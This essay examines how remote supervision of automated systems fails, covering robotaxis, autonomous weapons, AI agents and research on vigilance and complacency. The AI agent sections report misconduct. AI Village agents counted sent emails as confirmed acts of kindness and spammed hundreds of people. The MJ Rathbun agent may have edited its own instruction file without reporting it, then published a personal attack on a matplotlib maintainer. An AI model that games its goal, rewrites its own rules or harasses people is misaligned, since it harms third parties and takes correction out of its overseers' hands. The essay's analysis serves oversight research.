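# Automated systems left to a distant, inattentive operator: how supervision fails and what is done about it

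## Remote supervision and the argument that inattention makes it dangerous

In remote supervision, a person sets the goals and limits of an automated system, leaves it to act somewhere else, and checks on it from time to time. Robotaxis, military drones, driverless trains, automated trading and AI agents all involve some version of it. AI agents are AI models with tools that let them take actions, such as running commands or sending messages, over many steps.

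Suppose a shop owner has an AI agent tell customers when their orders will arrive. She forbids it to give refunds or discounts and plans to check its log every eight hours. After she leaves, a supplier changes its date format, and the agent starts reading 5 June as 6 May. It sends one wrong message a minute, which neither rule forbids, and it reports no error. The amount of damage depends mostly on the kind of supervision she has set up, which people describe using several overlapping sets of terms.

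### What a remote operator does

A remote operator is the person responsible for a system that acts somewhere else. The term covers quite different jobs, and standards for automated vehicles distinguish two of them.

Remote driving means directly controlling a vehicle's motion from a distance. The British standards body BSI (2023) includes steering, braking and accelerating, but also monitoring the road in order to make immediate, safety-critical interventions, so a person who only watches, ready to brake, counts as driving.

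Remote assistance means responding to a vehicle's requests for help or suggesting a path while its own software keeps driving. BSI excludes any immediate safety-critical intervention from it. The robotaxi company Waymo uses remote assistance, and its *Advice, not control* (2026) states that assistants do not continuously monitor any vehicle. They respond to requests from the car, and its software can reject their answers. In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 vehicles. Tesla told an investigation by the office of US Senator Edward J. Markey that its remote staff can also take over a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour (*Remote Back Seat Operators*, 2026).

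Koopman, who works on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* that this is the wrong line to draw for safety. He thinks what matters is whether the remote person's decision can hurt someone, whether or not that person has a steering wheel. He cites a January 2024 incident in which a Waymo car went through a red light on a remote operator's incorrect command, and a moped rider with a green light fell and slid. He seems right that advice can do harm, but the distinction still matters because it reflects whether anyone is watching the car when it has not asked for help.

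Supervisory control is the broader idea, and it fits the shop owner best. The term belongs to Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, defined it as a situation in which a person interprets what is happening with the aid of a computer and specifies subgoals, which a computer then tries to reach automatically. He gave the supervisor six jobs:

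- plan the work
- teach the machine, meaning give it commands
- monitor how it carries them out
- discover when it has failed or finished
- intervene in emergencies, take over by hand or reprogram it
- learn from experience

Sheridan also expected a gap in space and time between the computer the person interacts with and the computer doing the task, because of slow links or because one station serves many machines. Even so, he pictured the remote machines as "closely-watched and frequently reprogrammed robots". The shop owner has done the planning and teaching but has mostly given up the monitoring.

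Infrequent contact alone does not make supervisory control reckless. Fong et al. use the example of the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity, which ran on command sequences that operators sent once a day.

### Loops, oversight and control

Military writers sort the same arrangements by where the person stands relative to a "loop" of machine action. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, gives the standard version:

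| Position of the person | What the machine does | What the person can do |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Performs a task, then stops and waits | Approve or refuse before it continues |
| On the loop | Keeps going without waiting | Halt it |
| Out of the loop | Keeps going | Nothing in time; the person learns of the result afterwards |

These labels apply to tasks, not whole machines. CNAS's *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), from the think tank where Scharre worked, gives the example of a self-driving car, which changes lanes on its own while a person presumably picks the destination.

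A bigger difficulty is that the labels describe what a person could do and give little information about what the person is actually doing. Human Rights Watch ran into this when it defined fully autonomous weapons. It included some weapons with a human on the loop because the supervision is so limited that the weapons are effectively out of the loop. Similarly, the shop owner counts as on the loop because she can stop the agent whenever she likes, even though she is out of it for eight hours at a stretch. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, a law article about the US Department of Defense, grants that the loop has undoubted appeal as a simplified picture of how people relate to automated processes. But the picture leaves out what the operator is actually doing, which is the main variable when the operator is absent.

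Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, draw a more useful distinction here, between control and oversight. Control operates before or during a system's activity and aims to prevent failures. It includes programmed limits and a person who approves each step or can shut the system down. Oversight either operates through policy and governance or reviews what has already happened. It works by detecting failures, repairing them, or giving people reasons to avoid future ones. The boundary depends partly on how one defines the system, so an inspector at the end of a production line can count as a control within the factory or as oversight of the machines. Manheim and Homewood add that any oversight meant to prevent harm must lead to a control. An alarm, for example, must reach someone who can stop the system.

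In these terms the owner has two controls, both irrelevant to dates, and one act of oversight every eight hours.

### The argument

The argument that inattention makes remote supervision dangerous has five premises and a conclusion. All six are empirical claims, so evidence could weaken any of them.

1. Instructions fixed in advance will not cover everything. This is not true of every machine. Manheim and Homewood point to the fuel injector, which runs too fast for a human watcher and does not need one, because its designers can formalize every scenario in which the limits have to hold. For AI agents, the premise would weaken if agents reliably recognized situations outside their instructions and stopped to ask. The next section looks at MJ Rathbun, a real agent whose operator left it running.

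2. The operator's attention lapses. Sheridan, in *Automation*, put misplaced trust and the abandonment of responsibility on the same list as physical and temporal separation from a task, under the heading of alienation. Psychologists have studied vigilance directly, and the premise would weaken if their work showed that alarms, breaks or better displays keep detection high through long quiet periods.

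3. One person has many systems. This matters less if the systems seldom need help and seldom need it at the same moment. For robotaxis, outsiders cannot easily check. Markey's office asked seven companies how often remote staff intervene, and all seven refused to disclose it.

4. A request for a decision may get a poor answer. Evidence that people usually catch the bad requests would count against this, and so would evidence that systems reject bad answers. Every company assured Markey's office that its software would ignore dangerous advice. The office's report sets against this a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car had passed a school bus with its stop sign out, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

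5. When nobody responds, the system may continue, or may stop unsafely. Several robotaxi companies say their cars pull over if they lose timely contact with remote staff. If machines can nearly always reach a safe stop unaided, the premise fails for them. It is weak for the shop's agent too, which could pause in the middle of its mailing at very little cost.

6. So harm runs on until someone notices. Even if all five premises hold, this would be a mild conclusion if somebody else noticed quickly: a second program watching the first, say, or an annoyed customer on the phone. The records of real delays, which come later, decide how mild.

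The premise about incomplete instructions explains how the mistake arises, and those about lapsed attention and too many systems explain why the operator does not see it. The remaining two rule out the ways a system could still be safe with an inattentive operator, either by asking for help and getting a good answer or by stopping. If an engineer made either of those dependable, the argument would fail even if the operator remained just as distracted.

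The claim that inattention causes harm also assumes that an attentive person would have done better, which needs to be shown in each field. Scharre, who wants people kept in the loop for weapons, acknowledges that people make errors too. An operator who watches closely also has more chances to intervene wrongly.

### How long a fault runs

Scharre defines damage potential as the damage a failed system could do before a human operator could take corrective action. It depends on the inherent hazard of the task in its setting and on the time from failure to correction. He notes that slow communications delay correction, as does the time a person takes to understand that something is wrong and what to do about it.

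The supervision gap is the time during which a system acts wrongly and nobody able to correct it does so. Splitting it into parts gives

$$\text{supervision gap} = t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{act}}$$

and, if the fault does harm at a steady rate $r$,

$$\text{harm} = r \times \text{supervision gap}.$$

In the shop example, the faulty agent sends one wrong message a minute and the owner checks every 8 hours. If the fault is equally likely to start at any moment between two checks, it runs for an average of 4 hours before the next check, producing 240 wrong messages. With checks every 30 minutes, the average falls to 15 minutes and 15 messages. Process engineers use the same rule of thumb. *The best sample interval for process control*, a trade guide, puts the delay that sampling adds to a control loop at about half the sampling interval.

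Those figures cover only the delay in noticing. If the owner then needs half an hour to work out what went wrong and stop it, the totals become 270 and 45, so checking sixteen times as often cuts the harm by a factor of six. Past some point, better logs and a quicker off switch help more than extra checks.

The figures also assume that she spots the fault the first time she looks, which is just what the premise about attention denies. Let $T$ be the interval between checks and let each check catch the fault with probability $p$, independently of the others. The average wait is then

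$$T\left(\frac{1}{p} - \frac{1}{2}\right).$$

At $p = 1$ this is half the interval, as before. If she catches the fault only half the time, 8-hour checks let it run for 12 hours on average, or 720 messages. A glance every 30 minutes that catches one fault in ten lets through 285 messages on average, which is worse than one careful look every 8 hours. Assuming that the checks are independent is generous, because an owner who saw the wrong date once and thought it looked fine will probably think so again.

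None of this makes constant checking the right policy, because checking costs something. Sheridan (1970), in *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample*, treated the wait between looks as a quantity to optimize and gave a Bayesian procedure for choosing it. A much cruder model is enough to show the trade-off. Let a check cost $c$ and let faults arrive at rate $\lambda$, with the owner catching each one at the next check. The cost per unit of time is roughly $c/T + \lambda r T/2$, which is smallest at

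$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{\lambda r}}.$$

If the agent develops a fault once in 30 days and a check is as much trouble to the owner as ten wrong messages, the best interval between checks is about 15 and a half hours. On these numbers, her habit of checking every 8 hours is a little more frequent than it needs to be. At a hundred wrong messages a minute, the best interval falls to about an hour and a half. Checking rarely can therefore be sensible, unless the operator has misjudged how often the system fails or how fast it does damage. People do not seem to choose the best interval naturally. *Supervisory sampling and control*, a laboratory experiment in which people chose when to sample a process and paid for each sample, found several consistent departures from the optimal strategy.

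### What makes the harm large

Speed is the most obvious factor, since it raises $r$ directly. CNAS cites the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost nearly 10% of its value in a few minutes as an automated trade interacted with high-frequency trading algorithms too fast for people to intervene. Manheim and Homewood describe the general problem as harm arriving faster than a person can understand and react. An attentive operator can then do no more than an absent one, so any protection has to be in place beforehand.

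Errors multiply when many copies of a system are running. If 500 shops run the same agent and buy from the same supplier, an average of 240 wrong messages per shop adds up to 120,000, and each owner sees only her own share. Scharre has a similar worry about autonomous weapons. A single weapon could keep engaging the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition, and if others of its type have the same flaw, a military could face large numbers of them failing at once. The rarity of individual failures is little reassurance, because the failures are not independent.

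Finding a fault sooner helps less when the damage can't be undone. A bank that discovers a fraud late can sometimes still reverse the transaction, one of Manheim and Homewood's examples of errors that can be fixed afterwards at acceptable cost. The shop owner can send a correction, and most of her 240 customers will lose nothing, though some may have taken a day off work to wait for a parcel. But if the agent had been deleting order records with no backup, finding the fault after 15 minutes would save only the records it had not yet reached. Where a single action can do most of the damage, even quick detection helps little, and the operator needs a control that works before the action happens.

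## Instructions set in advance and left running

A control applied before an action is usually an instruction that someone wrote earlier, with certain situations in mind. When a different situation arises, the system still has to act, and the old instruction determines what it does. The shop owner had the agent pass on the supplier's delivery dates. When the format changed, that instruction led the agent to send customers a date that had already passed, which she had never decided to do.

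### How an old instruction decides a new case

Suppose a customer asks the agent to send a parcel to a new address. The owner's instructions ban refunds and discounts but don't mention addresses, so the agent has to treat the omission as either permission or refusal. If it allows the change, a thief with an order number can redirect the parcel, and if it refuses, customers who have just moved house can't redirect theirs. Either way, the shop now has a policy the owner didn't choose. She can add a rule about addresses once she hears of the problem, but her instructions will still cover only the cases she has thought of.

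An instruction can also be right when she writes it and wrong later. It rests on assumptions about suppliers, prices, software, the law and so on, most of which she never wrote down. Say there are $n$ of them, each failing independently at rate $\mu$. The chance that all of them still hold after time $t$ is

$$e^{-n\mu t}.$$

If an instruction depends on 20 assumptions that each fail once in two years on average, the chance that all of them still hold is 97% after a day, 83% after a week and 44% after 30 days. These numbers are invented, but they show how an instruction can become outdated within a month even though each assumption looks stable. Rereading the instruction helps only with the assumptions the operator thinks to check.

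The system can change as well. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found eight underlying assumptions that AI agents weaken. One is that the system in use is still the system that was tested. An agent that keeps memories between sessions changes from week to week, even if nobody has declared a change, and it may gain new tools and sources of information while running. An owner who tested her instructions carefully in March could be relying in April on results from a slightly different agent.

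### A vague goal: the AI Village emails

Goals leave more open than rules do, because the system has to work out what would count as success. In AI Village, a public experiment run by a non-profit called Sage, AI agents with their own computers and email accounts pursue goals that Sage sets. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the organisers' own account, reproduces the message they gave to ten agents on 22 December 2025. The agents were to do as many acts of kindness as possible by the end of the week, for a variety of people. An act would count only if the agents got confirmation that the person appreciated it.

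In the emails that came to light, the agents counted something other than the confirmation their goal called for. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, pieced together one case from the agents' logs. On Christmas Day an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 found the email address of Rob Pike, who co-created the programming language Go, by adding ".patch" to the web address of one of his code changes. It typed six paragraphs of thanks and recorded the act as complete when the number of messages in its Sent folder rose from 58 to 59. Another agent sent a thank-you note to a teaching non-profit with "no reply needed" in the subject line, which more or less ruled out any confirmation.

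Pike was furious. AI Digest confirms that the agents sent hundreds of unsolicited emails to developers and educators, and that two well-known programmers, Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum, complained. Most of the page's narrative is an AI-written summary that carries a warning about possible inaccuracies, and its timeline apparently has van Rossum complaining before the agent had emailed him. The exact timings therefore deserve little weight, but the kickoff message and the overall story seem reliable.

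On 26 December the organisers told the agents not to email anyone who hadn't contacted them first. The agents stopped emailing and began preparing contributions to open-source projects. According to the summary, the organisers banned those too within the hour. As with the address problem, each new rule covered only the case that had just come up.

Adam Binksmith, one of the project's creators, replied to Willison that the emails had probably wasted very little of anyone's time, and that researchers need to give agents access to the real world to see how they handle real tasks. But he conceded that the rule should have come sooner. Over two weeks that autumn, agents in the same project had sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists, most of which contained factual errors or made-up information. The organisers had therefore seen this kind of behaviour before they set a goal likely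 to lead to more of it.

### MJ Rathbun

A case in February 2026 did more damage to one person, Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the widely used Python charting library matplotlib. The agent involved, MJ Rathbun, could rewrite its own instructions. Most of what is known about the set-up comes from the agent's anonymous operator, whose account Shambaugh published in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

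The operator ran the agent on OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, inside an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The agent's task was to find and fix bugs in scientific open-source software. The operator had it create scheduled jobs to check for mentions of its name, look for projects, submit code and respond to issues, and told it to manage those jobs itself. The operator also told it to keep a public blog, which let the operator read about its work without receiving messages.

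A text file called SOUL.md described the agent's character. It called the agent a "scientific programming God" and instructed it to have strong opinions, champion free speech, not stand down when it was right, and work things out for itself before asking for help. According to the file, the only real rule was not to be an asshole or leak private information, and everything else was allowed.

Shambaugh notes that OpenClaw's default version of this file invites the agent to update it. The operator did not know when two of the most combative lines, about standing down and free speech, were added or changed. The file also included an instruction for the agent to report any edits to its user. Either the agent made no such report, the operator didn't take it in, or the operator had written the lines and forgotten.

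The events themselves went roughly like this:

1. The agent submitted a small performance improvement to matplotlib.
2. Shambaugh closed the submission. As he explains, the project requires a human in the loop for new code, and the maintainers had set this task aside for beginners to learn on.
3. The agent researched him and published a blog post of about 1,100 words accusing him of gatekeeping. Willison (2026) records that it then replied on the closed submission with a link to the post and the charge that his prejudice was hurting matplotlib.
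4. It later published an apology but left the attack online, and went on submitting code to other projects.

Shambaugh used the agent's public activity records to plot when it was active. It worked at regular intervals, day and night, over a 59-hour stretch from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning, and the attack came 8 hours into that stretch. The operator left the agent running for six days after the attack and never explained why.

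The operator described supervising the agent throughout with replies of five to ten words. When the agent reported comments on its code, the operator usually answered, "you respond, dont ask me". When it reported the angry reaction to the attack post, the operator told it to act more professionally. The premise that instructions never cover everything would be weaker if agents stopped to ask about unfamiliar situations, but this agent did bring some of them to its operator, who told it not to ask.

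The file did contain a rule against being an asshole, which presumably covers a personal attack on a volunteer. But that rule was vague and surrounded by more pointed advice about not backing down. An attentive person reading the draft would have had little trouble seeing which should take priority.

All this assumes the truth of the operator's account, which nobody can verify. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote and published the attack without the operator directing or approving it, 20% that the operator did direct or approve it, and 5% that a human was posing as an agent. In the first case, he thinks the truth lies somewhere between the operator writing a combative file and the agent making the file combative through its own edits.

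The operator's word is not the only evidence that the agent acted autonomously. The agent produced posts of about a thousand words back to back, faster than a person could have researched and written them. The operator's own post has spelling mistakes and differs from the agent's in voice and apostrophe style. The attack also stayed up after the apology, which suggests that nobody was monitoring the blog.

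On the other side, the operator is anonymous, may have made up the soul file, and released no activity logs. The delay in coming forward looks bad, and so does the apology, which was conditional on the experiment having "personally harmed" Shambaugh, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. Willison thought the behaviour plausible for an OpenClaw agent but pointed out that prompting an agent to do such things is trivial.

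The activity record seems to be good evidence against a human posing as an agent, since few people could keep up that rhythm for 59 hours. It is much weaker evidence that the operator didn't order the attack, because typing one sentence at hour seven would have been enough. Shambaugh argues that the exact scenario doesn't matter much, because personalised harassment now takes little effort either way. That's fair if the worry is harassment. But if the operator did order the attack, the episode is evidence of deliberate misuse and only weak evidence about inattention. Even if the operator lied, the public record shows that the agent kept submitting code for days after its attack had become notorious.

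### Weapons that select their own targets

A landmine is a crude version of the same arrangement. Someone decides in advance to blow up whatever presses on it, and that decision may stay in force for decades after the war. Autonomous weapons follow more selective instructions. Under the 2012 US definition, as reported by the Federation of American Scientists, such a weapon selects and attacks targets after activation without further intervention by a human operator. A commander might choose a type of vehicle to target, an area and a period, and leave the weapon to find individual vehicles. There is no agreed international definition (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

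*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense policy better known as Directive 3000.09, aims to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. It requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a timeframe and geographic area that match the intentions of the commander and operator. A weapon that can't do so must end the attack or get further input from the operator. The directive sets no maximum time or area. It also doesn't ban any particular weapon, as an official told Breaking Defense when the 2023 version came out.

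According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. On 24 July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending. The deadline passed in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it.

It's easy to see why anyone would limit time and area. Imagine a weapon that looks for military trucks and sometimes mistakes civilian trucks for them. The commander has checked that the area is clear at launch. If civilian trucks then enter at rate $\lambda$ per square kilometre per hour, the number that the weapon might mistake for targets is on average

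$$\lambda A T$$

for an area $A$ and a time $T$. With one truck an hour entering every 10 square kilometres, half an hour over 10 square kilometres exposes half a truck on average, and five hours over 100 square kilometres exposes 50. Because the two limits multiply, tightening both is very effective. They do nothing, however, about the chance that the weapon misidentifies a truck that does turn up, and they assume that the commander's check at launch was right.

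In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, asked states to agree on binding rules that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict, and ban the use of any autonomous weapon to target people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limiting how long, how widely and on what scale forces use them, and restricting the types of target, for instance to objects that are military by nature. It also proposed allowing their use only where no civilians are present, and requiring a human supervisor who can intervene and switch them off in time.

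The ICRC's approach differs from the American one mainly in who sets the limits. Directive 3000.09 requires the weapon to stay within the area and time the commander intended, even if the area is large and the time is long. The ICRC would rule out some targets and situations whatever the commander intends.

The best-known alleged use of such a weapon is a poor test of either approach. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces allied with the government in Tripoli had used drones and loitering munitions against retreating convoys in Libya the year before. A loitering munition flies around an area until it has a target and then dives into it. The panel named the Turkish-made Kargu-2 and described such weapons as programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator. It did not document a particular attack made in autonomous mode, or a death from one, though some news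 reports took its description to mean that a machine had hunted people down by itself for the first time. The manufacturer maintained that an operator has to approve each attack. The report is evidence that the weapon was in Libya, and perhaps of what it could do, but it doesn't establish how anyone used it.

The first argument for these weapons is that a weapon needing a person's approval is useless if the enemy has jammed its radio link, or if an incoming missile will arrive before the person has understood the screen. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes US targeting doctrine from April 2026, which states that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems.

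Supporters also point to cost and to the safety of their own crews. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* gives an estimate that drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine. That is a strong argument for cheap drones but a weaker one for autonomy, since people steer many of those drones to their targets. A better argument for autonomy might be that a munition that can recognise a tank, stays within a small area and switches itself off after 20 minutes could well be safer for civilians than the unguided artillery commanders would otherwise fire.

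One argument against these weapons is that some decisions can't be made at launch. Whether an attack is lawful can depend on a bus that has just pulled up beside the tank, or on a soldier who has just raised his hands, and a target description written an hour earlier won't include these changes. Restricting the weapons to empty sea or desert would address much of this problem, but it would also rule out many of the uses that make them attractive. Some opponents think it is unethical for a machine to make the decision at all, so a more accurate weapon wouldn't satisfy them. According to NDTV, the April doctrine itself warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. The Pentagon responded to the report by saying that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

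According to Just Security, some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and only doctrine and policy make them semi-autonomous. An assurance that a human makes the decision when such a weapon is used may be accurate today, but a new policy could remove that requirement without any change to the hardware.

### Limits fixed in advance

Since nobody can write instructions for every situation, operators and engineers also set limits that are supposed to hold even when the instructions are wrong. Most of them work by restricting where, when or how much a system can act. Suppose it takes $r$ actions an hour, each doing harm $h$ when something is wrong. If the permission expires after $E$ hours and the system may take at most $N$ actions, one undetected fault can do harm of at most

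$$h \times \min(rE,\; N).$$

This guarantee is useful because it requires no one's attention. It works well for the shop, where $h$ is small and the danger comes from the number of messages, but poorly for MJ Rathbun, which needed only one post to do harm.

Permitted operating conditions confine a system to situations that its designers have tested. A robotaxi company might allow its cars only on certain roads, below a certain speed, in decent weather. Richard and colleagues recommend similar limits, called bounded mission envelopes, for military agents, and argue that evidence can support narrow claims about such a system even when it can't support broad ones. But someone or something must notice when the conditions no longer hold. The shop's agent could have a rule to work only with date formats it has seen before, but "05/06" looks the same before and after the change.

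Geographic limits are easier to enforce, since a vehicle can usually determine its location, but they don't ensure that it behaves well inside the boundary. The software equivalent is a limit on which machines, accounts and websites an agent can reach. MJ Rathbun's isolated virtual machine was one such limit, but it was built to stop the operator's personal data from leaking out. The agent could still reach the code-hosting site and the blog, because it needed them for its work.

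Giving a system broad access makes narrower rules hard to enforce. Willison first thought the AI Village organisers should have disabled the agents' email accounts instead of telling them not to write to strangers. He then realised that agents with unrestricted use of a web browser could register for free email elsewhere. Disabling an account does little unless the operator also restricts the browser.

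An expiry time keeps an instruction from running indefinitely after it has gone out of date or its operator has stopped paying attention. If MJ Rathbun's permission had lasted 24 hours, the agent would still have published its attack 8 hours into the run, but it would have stopped 16 hours later instead of continuing for days. The post would have stayed up. Richard and colleagues also want expiry conditions for test evidence and a named owner for any remaining uncertainty, so that a decision to put a system into service lapses unless somebody renews it. This only helps if renewal involves looking at the system again, and a person who renews the same permission every morning may soon do it without looking. The system also needs a safe way to stop when its permission expires, since an abrupt stop can be dangerous.

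Spending caps have become common, mostly because agents can run up large bills. Willison cites Uber, which limits each employee to $1,500 a month for each AI coding tool. Torii's *Google shipped hard monthly spend caps for AI agents*, a software vendor's blog post, counts five new spending controls from large AI and cloud companies between June and August 2026. A cap protects the person who pays, but it protects everyone else only to the extent that harming them costs money, and often it costs almost nothing. If sending an email costs a tenth of a cent, an agent can send 1.5 million emails before it reaches a $1,500 cap.

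*AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces a message that the security writer Bruce Schneier received from a sender describing itself as an AI agent. The sender said it had $4.75, a metered budget for running its model, and 24 hours to turn the money into $10. It said three rules barred it from borrowing its operator's identity, forging documents or getting round identity checks, and claiming to be human. These claims may be false, and one unwanted email is a minor problem. But if they are true, the operator had set a cap, a deadline and thoughtful rules, and the agent could still email a stranger without breaking any of them.

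The remaining remedy is to put the rules where the system can't edit them. In OpenClaw, the agent could edit the soul file that was supposed to govern it. Making the file read-only would be easy, and the operator would at least know what the instructions were. This might have prevented the whole affair if the agent gradually became combative by editing the file, but it would only have preserved the combative lines if the operator wrote them. Even if the file stays the same, notes the agent keeps or blog posts it rereads can also change its behaviour.

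An agent may fail to follow a rule even when the rule is in a read-only file. A stronger safeguard is a separate program that sits between the agent and the outside world and blocks certain actions. Richard and colleagues call these executable runtime constraints. Somebody has to express each rule in terms that a program can test. A program can easily test "No more than five emails a day" or "no emails to people who haven't written first", but not "Don't be an asshole", which was the rule that mattered to Shambaugh. The operator could have had a program hold every blog post that named a person until a human had read it. That would probably have stopped the attack if the operator, who had told the agent not to ask, had been willing to read the drafts.

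## Why supervisors stop watching

Requiring a person to read every draft helps only if the person does so. The shop owner can open her log every eight hours, as planned, and still miss the wrong dates. The chance $p$ that a check catches a fault depends on her as well as on the log, and it tends to fall. Psychologists have described several ways this happens, with different causes, so a remedy for one may not help with another, or may make it worse.

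### Long watches

The vigilance decrement is the decline in people's ability to detect rare events the longer they watch for them. During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force suspected that radar operators, who spent hours waiting for faint blips, missed more of them as a watch wore on, and it asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. In his best-known experiment, published in 1948, people watched a pointer move round a blank dial in regular steps and had to report the occasional step of double length. Their accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour, then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Cabrall, Eriksson and de Winter (2018) note in their research survey, *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?*, that accuracy declined even though the watchers had clear instructions and wanted to do well.

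Later researchers found the same decline outside radar, in cyber intrusion detection, semi-automated train operation and industrial process control. The decline widens the supervision gap moderately. If the chance of catching a fault at each look drops from 90% to 80%, the average time before it is caught rises by about 23%, from 0.61 to 0.75 of the interval between looks.

This is mainly a problem for someone who sits in a control room for hours. It matters less to the shop owner, whose checks take five minutes. She has trouble staying attentive because the log has been fine every time she has checked it before.

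### Trust in a system that usually works

Automation complacency means checking a system less because it has usually been right. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh reported what they described as the first empirical evidence that complacency harms performance. People in a simulated cockpit did some tasks by hand and had to catch failures in the automation that handled another. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some people and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, the first group was substantially worse at detecting failures.

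When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the system's reliability was constant. Complacency therefore seems to be more a way of dividing attention than a kind of sleepiness. People with several things to do pay less attention to whatever seems to manage without them. Research on where supervisors look is consistent with this. *Attune* (Zhou, Hong and Porfirio, 2026) lists four things that predict a shift of attention: how conspicuous a place is, how likely the person thinks it is that something will happen there, how much it is worth seeing, and how much effort it takes to look. Supervisors expect little to happen in a system that behaves the same way every day, so they are less likely to look at it.

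Some of this decline in checking is sensible. On the crude model of checking costs, an owner whose agent becomes a hundred times more reliable should check it a tenth as often. Each fault then runs ten times longer, but faults are a hundred times rarer, so total harm still falls to a tenth. Checking a better system less often is complacency only if the operator cuts back further than its reliability justifies.

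Supervisors can easily overestimate a system's reliability after a run of successes, which is weaker evidence than it feels. If an agent has handled 1,000 orders without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. That estimate applies to future orders only if they resemble the past ones, and they no longer do if, for example, a supplier changes its date format.

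### Boredom and distraction

A bored operator has nothing to do and looks for something else to occupy her, whereas a complacent one may already be busy with other useful work. In a 2013 experiment by Mary Cummings and colleagues, people supervised several simulated unmanned vehicles through a long session that required very little of them, in conditions close to a remote operator's working day. They were distracted for much of it, yet some of the best performers were among the distracted ones, apparently because they kept switching their attention back in time to help. Looking away is therefore a poor measure of failure by itself. How soon the operator looks back and whether she then sees what is wrong matter more.

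Boredom also seems to leave people less able to respond. *Requirements for Monitoring Inattention of the Responsible Human in an Autonomous Vehicle*, an unreviewed paper by DiMatteo, Berry and Czarnecki (2020), summarises an experiment by Saxby and colleagues with 168 participants in a driving simulator. For 30 minutes, one group steered along a curved road in gusting wind while the other supervised a car that drove itself. Everyone then drove by hand for four minutes, knowing that an emergency was coming. The people who had only supervised crashed more often, even though their first 30 minutes had been easier.

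Saxby's team attributed this to passive fatigue, the tiredness that comes from the effort of staying alert with nothing to do. DiMatteo and colleagues also describe a study by Solís-Marcos and colleagues in which performance deteriorated after only a few minutes of supervising, which seems too soon for fatigue. Young and Stanton propose instead that a person's attentional capacity shrinks to fit the task, so drivers whose car takes over the steering make less effort overall rather than using the spare effort to look for hazards. The two explanations imply different remedies, since rest should cure fatigue but won't help someone whose attention has shrunk to fit an undemanding job.

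### Taking over after a long time watching

The out-of-the-loop problem occurs when a person who has been monitoring a system instead of controlling it takes over slowly or poorly. This can happen even to someone who never looked away. Endsley and Kiris demonstrated it in 1995 with a navigation task in which an expert system, a program that gives specialist advice, did varying amounts of the work. When the system failed, people who had left more of the work to it took longer to make decisions and understood the situation less well. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from actively working things out to passively receiving information.

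Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, had already argued in 1983 that automation tends to produce this situation by its own success. Her argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Designers automate a process because human operators make mistakes.
2. They leave the operator with whatever they could not automate, and with monitoring the rest, which people do badly.
3. Because the automation usually works, the operator seldom controls the process by hand. Her skill fades, and she has only a vague idea of what the process is doing at any moment.
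4. She has to take over only when something has gone wrong, which is when the job needs more skill than usual.

The better the automation gets, the less practice the operator has had when it fails. A remote driver who takes the controls twice a year has this problem, and so does the shop owner, who may no longer remember what a normal delivery time is.

Bainbridge's argument undermines a safety case that relies on the operator, but it doesn't show that better automation makes a system more dangerous overall. Suppose an operator takes over once a week and botches one takeover in 20, or 2.6 a year. If engineers improve the system until she takes over only once every two years, she will botch at most one takeover in that time, even if she fails at every one. But a company that multiplies the new rate of takeovers by the old 5% will expect one botched takeover in 40 years, and may remove other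 protections because of that estimate.

### Hazards around cars and drones

Most of this research predates operators who supervise cars and drones from the same room. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compared monitoring the two in a simulator. Eighteen students and research staff watched a self-driving car or a drone travel by itself for about ten seconds. A tone then sounded, and up to three other vehicles converged on it from about 50 metres away at 15 metres per second. Participants pressed a key when they were ready to report how many vehicles there were, where they came from and in what order. Afterwards they rated their own awareness and workload.

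With screens alone, awareness scores averaged 21.3 for the car and 16.0 for the drone, and workload was higher for the drone. Hazards could approach the car from eight positions on one level, but the drone from 14 positions at three heights, so participants had more to track with the drone.

The experimenters also tried a vest that vibrated on the part of the body matching each hazard's direction. The vest raised the awareness scores without adding to the workload, even with the screens switched off. For the drone, the average with the vest alone was 21.5, about the same as for the car with ordinary screens.

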